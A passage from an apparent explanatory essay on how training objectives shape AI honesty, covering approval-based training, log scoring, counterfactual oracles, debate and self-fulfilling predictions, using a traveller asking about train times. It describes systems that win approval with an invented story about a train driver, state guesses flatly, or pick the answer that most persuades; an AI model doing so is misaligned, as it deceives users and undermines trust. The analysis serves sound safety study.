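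Both studies used models far smaller and older than those in use in 2026. The studies show that an approval objective can select for convincing falsehoods, but not how often current assistants produce them. DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that unjustified confidence is a structural consequence of training on human feedback, because such training rewards the impression of reliability. This is too general, since the effect depends on when people rate answers and what they can check. If travellers rated answers the morning after, they would mark down a system that had made them miss their trains, but they would still have no reason to mark down the story about the driver.

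### A predictor scored only on accuracy

Scoring truth can also discourage a system from expressing doubt. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a system that is 70% confident in 23:40 has an expected score of 0.7 if it states that answer flatly and 0 if it says "I don't know". DeVilling imagines a model that answers fifty questions with 70% confidence and gets thirty-five right. Its confidence is accurate, but if it states every answer flatly, its readers can't tell that they should doubt any of them.

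The developers could instead make the system state a probability and score that. Suppose it states probability *p* for 23:40 and 1 − *p* for 23:20, and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual time. If it is 70% sure of 23:40, its expected score is:

0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is the same formula as the one for the traveller's confidence, but it uses the number on the screen instead of the number in her head. The system does best by stating 0.7, and its score doesn't depend on whether anyone reads or believes that number.

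In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design in this spirit called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain observations and answer questions with probability estimates, without pursuing goals in the world or trying to please its users. It should pass the test for intention, because the accurate probability would be the same even if the traveller were certain of the truth.

A prediction can affect what it predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted system that predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless. Investors may then abandon the company and make the prediction true. If the system's score depends on the eventual price, its answer can affect its score through investors' beliefs, although the developers meant to reward only accuracy. This influence exists when they score predictions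 that people have already read and acted on, but not when they train the system only on records that its answers couldn't have affected, such as last year's departure times.

The counterfactual oracle, a design presented in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), removes this route by hiding some answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the procedure with a biased coin. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets 0 points, whether or not the answer is right. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and awards the points. The system therefore can't raise its score by influencing readers.

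This works only if someone can eventually find out the right answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to keep the climate healthy for a hundred years, where the developers would have to wait a century to award the points. They discuss a proposal to let two systems debate such questions and to reward the one that convinces the user. Debate is safer than rewarding a single persuasive answer because an opponent could expose an invented conversation with a train driver. But the reward again depends on what the user believes.

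A system with an accurate predictor also needs a way to choose what to tell people, since the predictor may give a probability of 1 both to "It leaves at 23:40" and to "There is a train after 23:00". Developers could add a rule that favours the answer that fits the question. Or they could use the predictor to estimate how confident the traveller would become after each of the three answers, and send her the answer with the highest estimate. The predictor would correctly give 0.9 for the story about the driver, so she would receive that story even though nobody had trained the predictor to persuade her.
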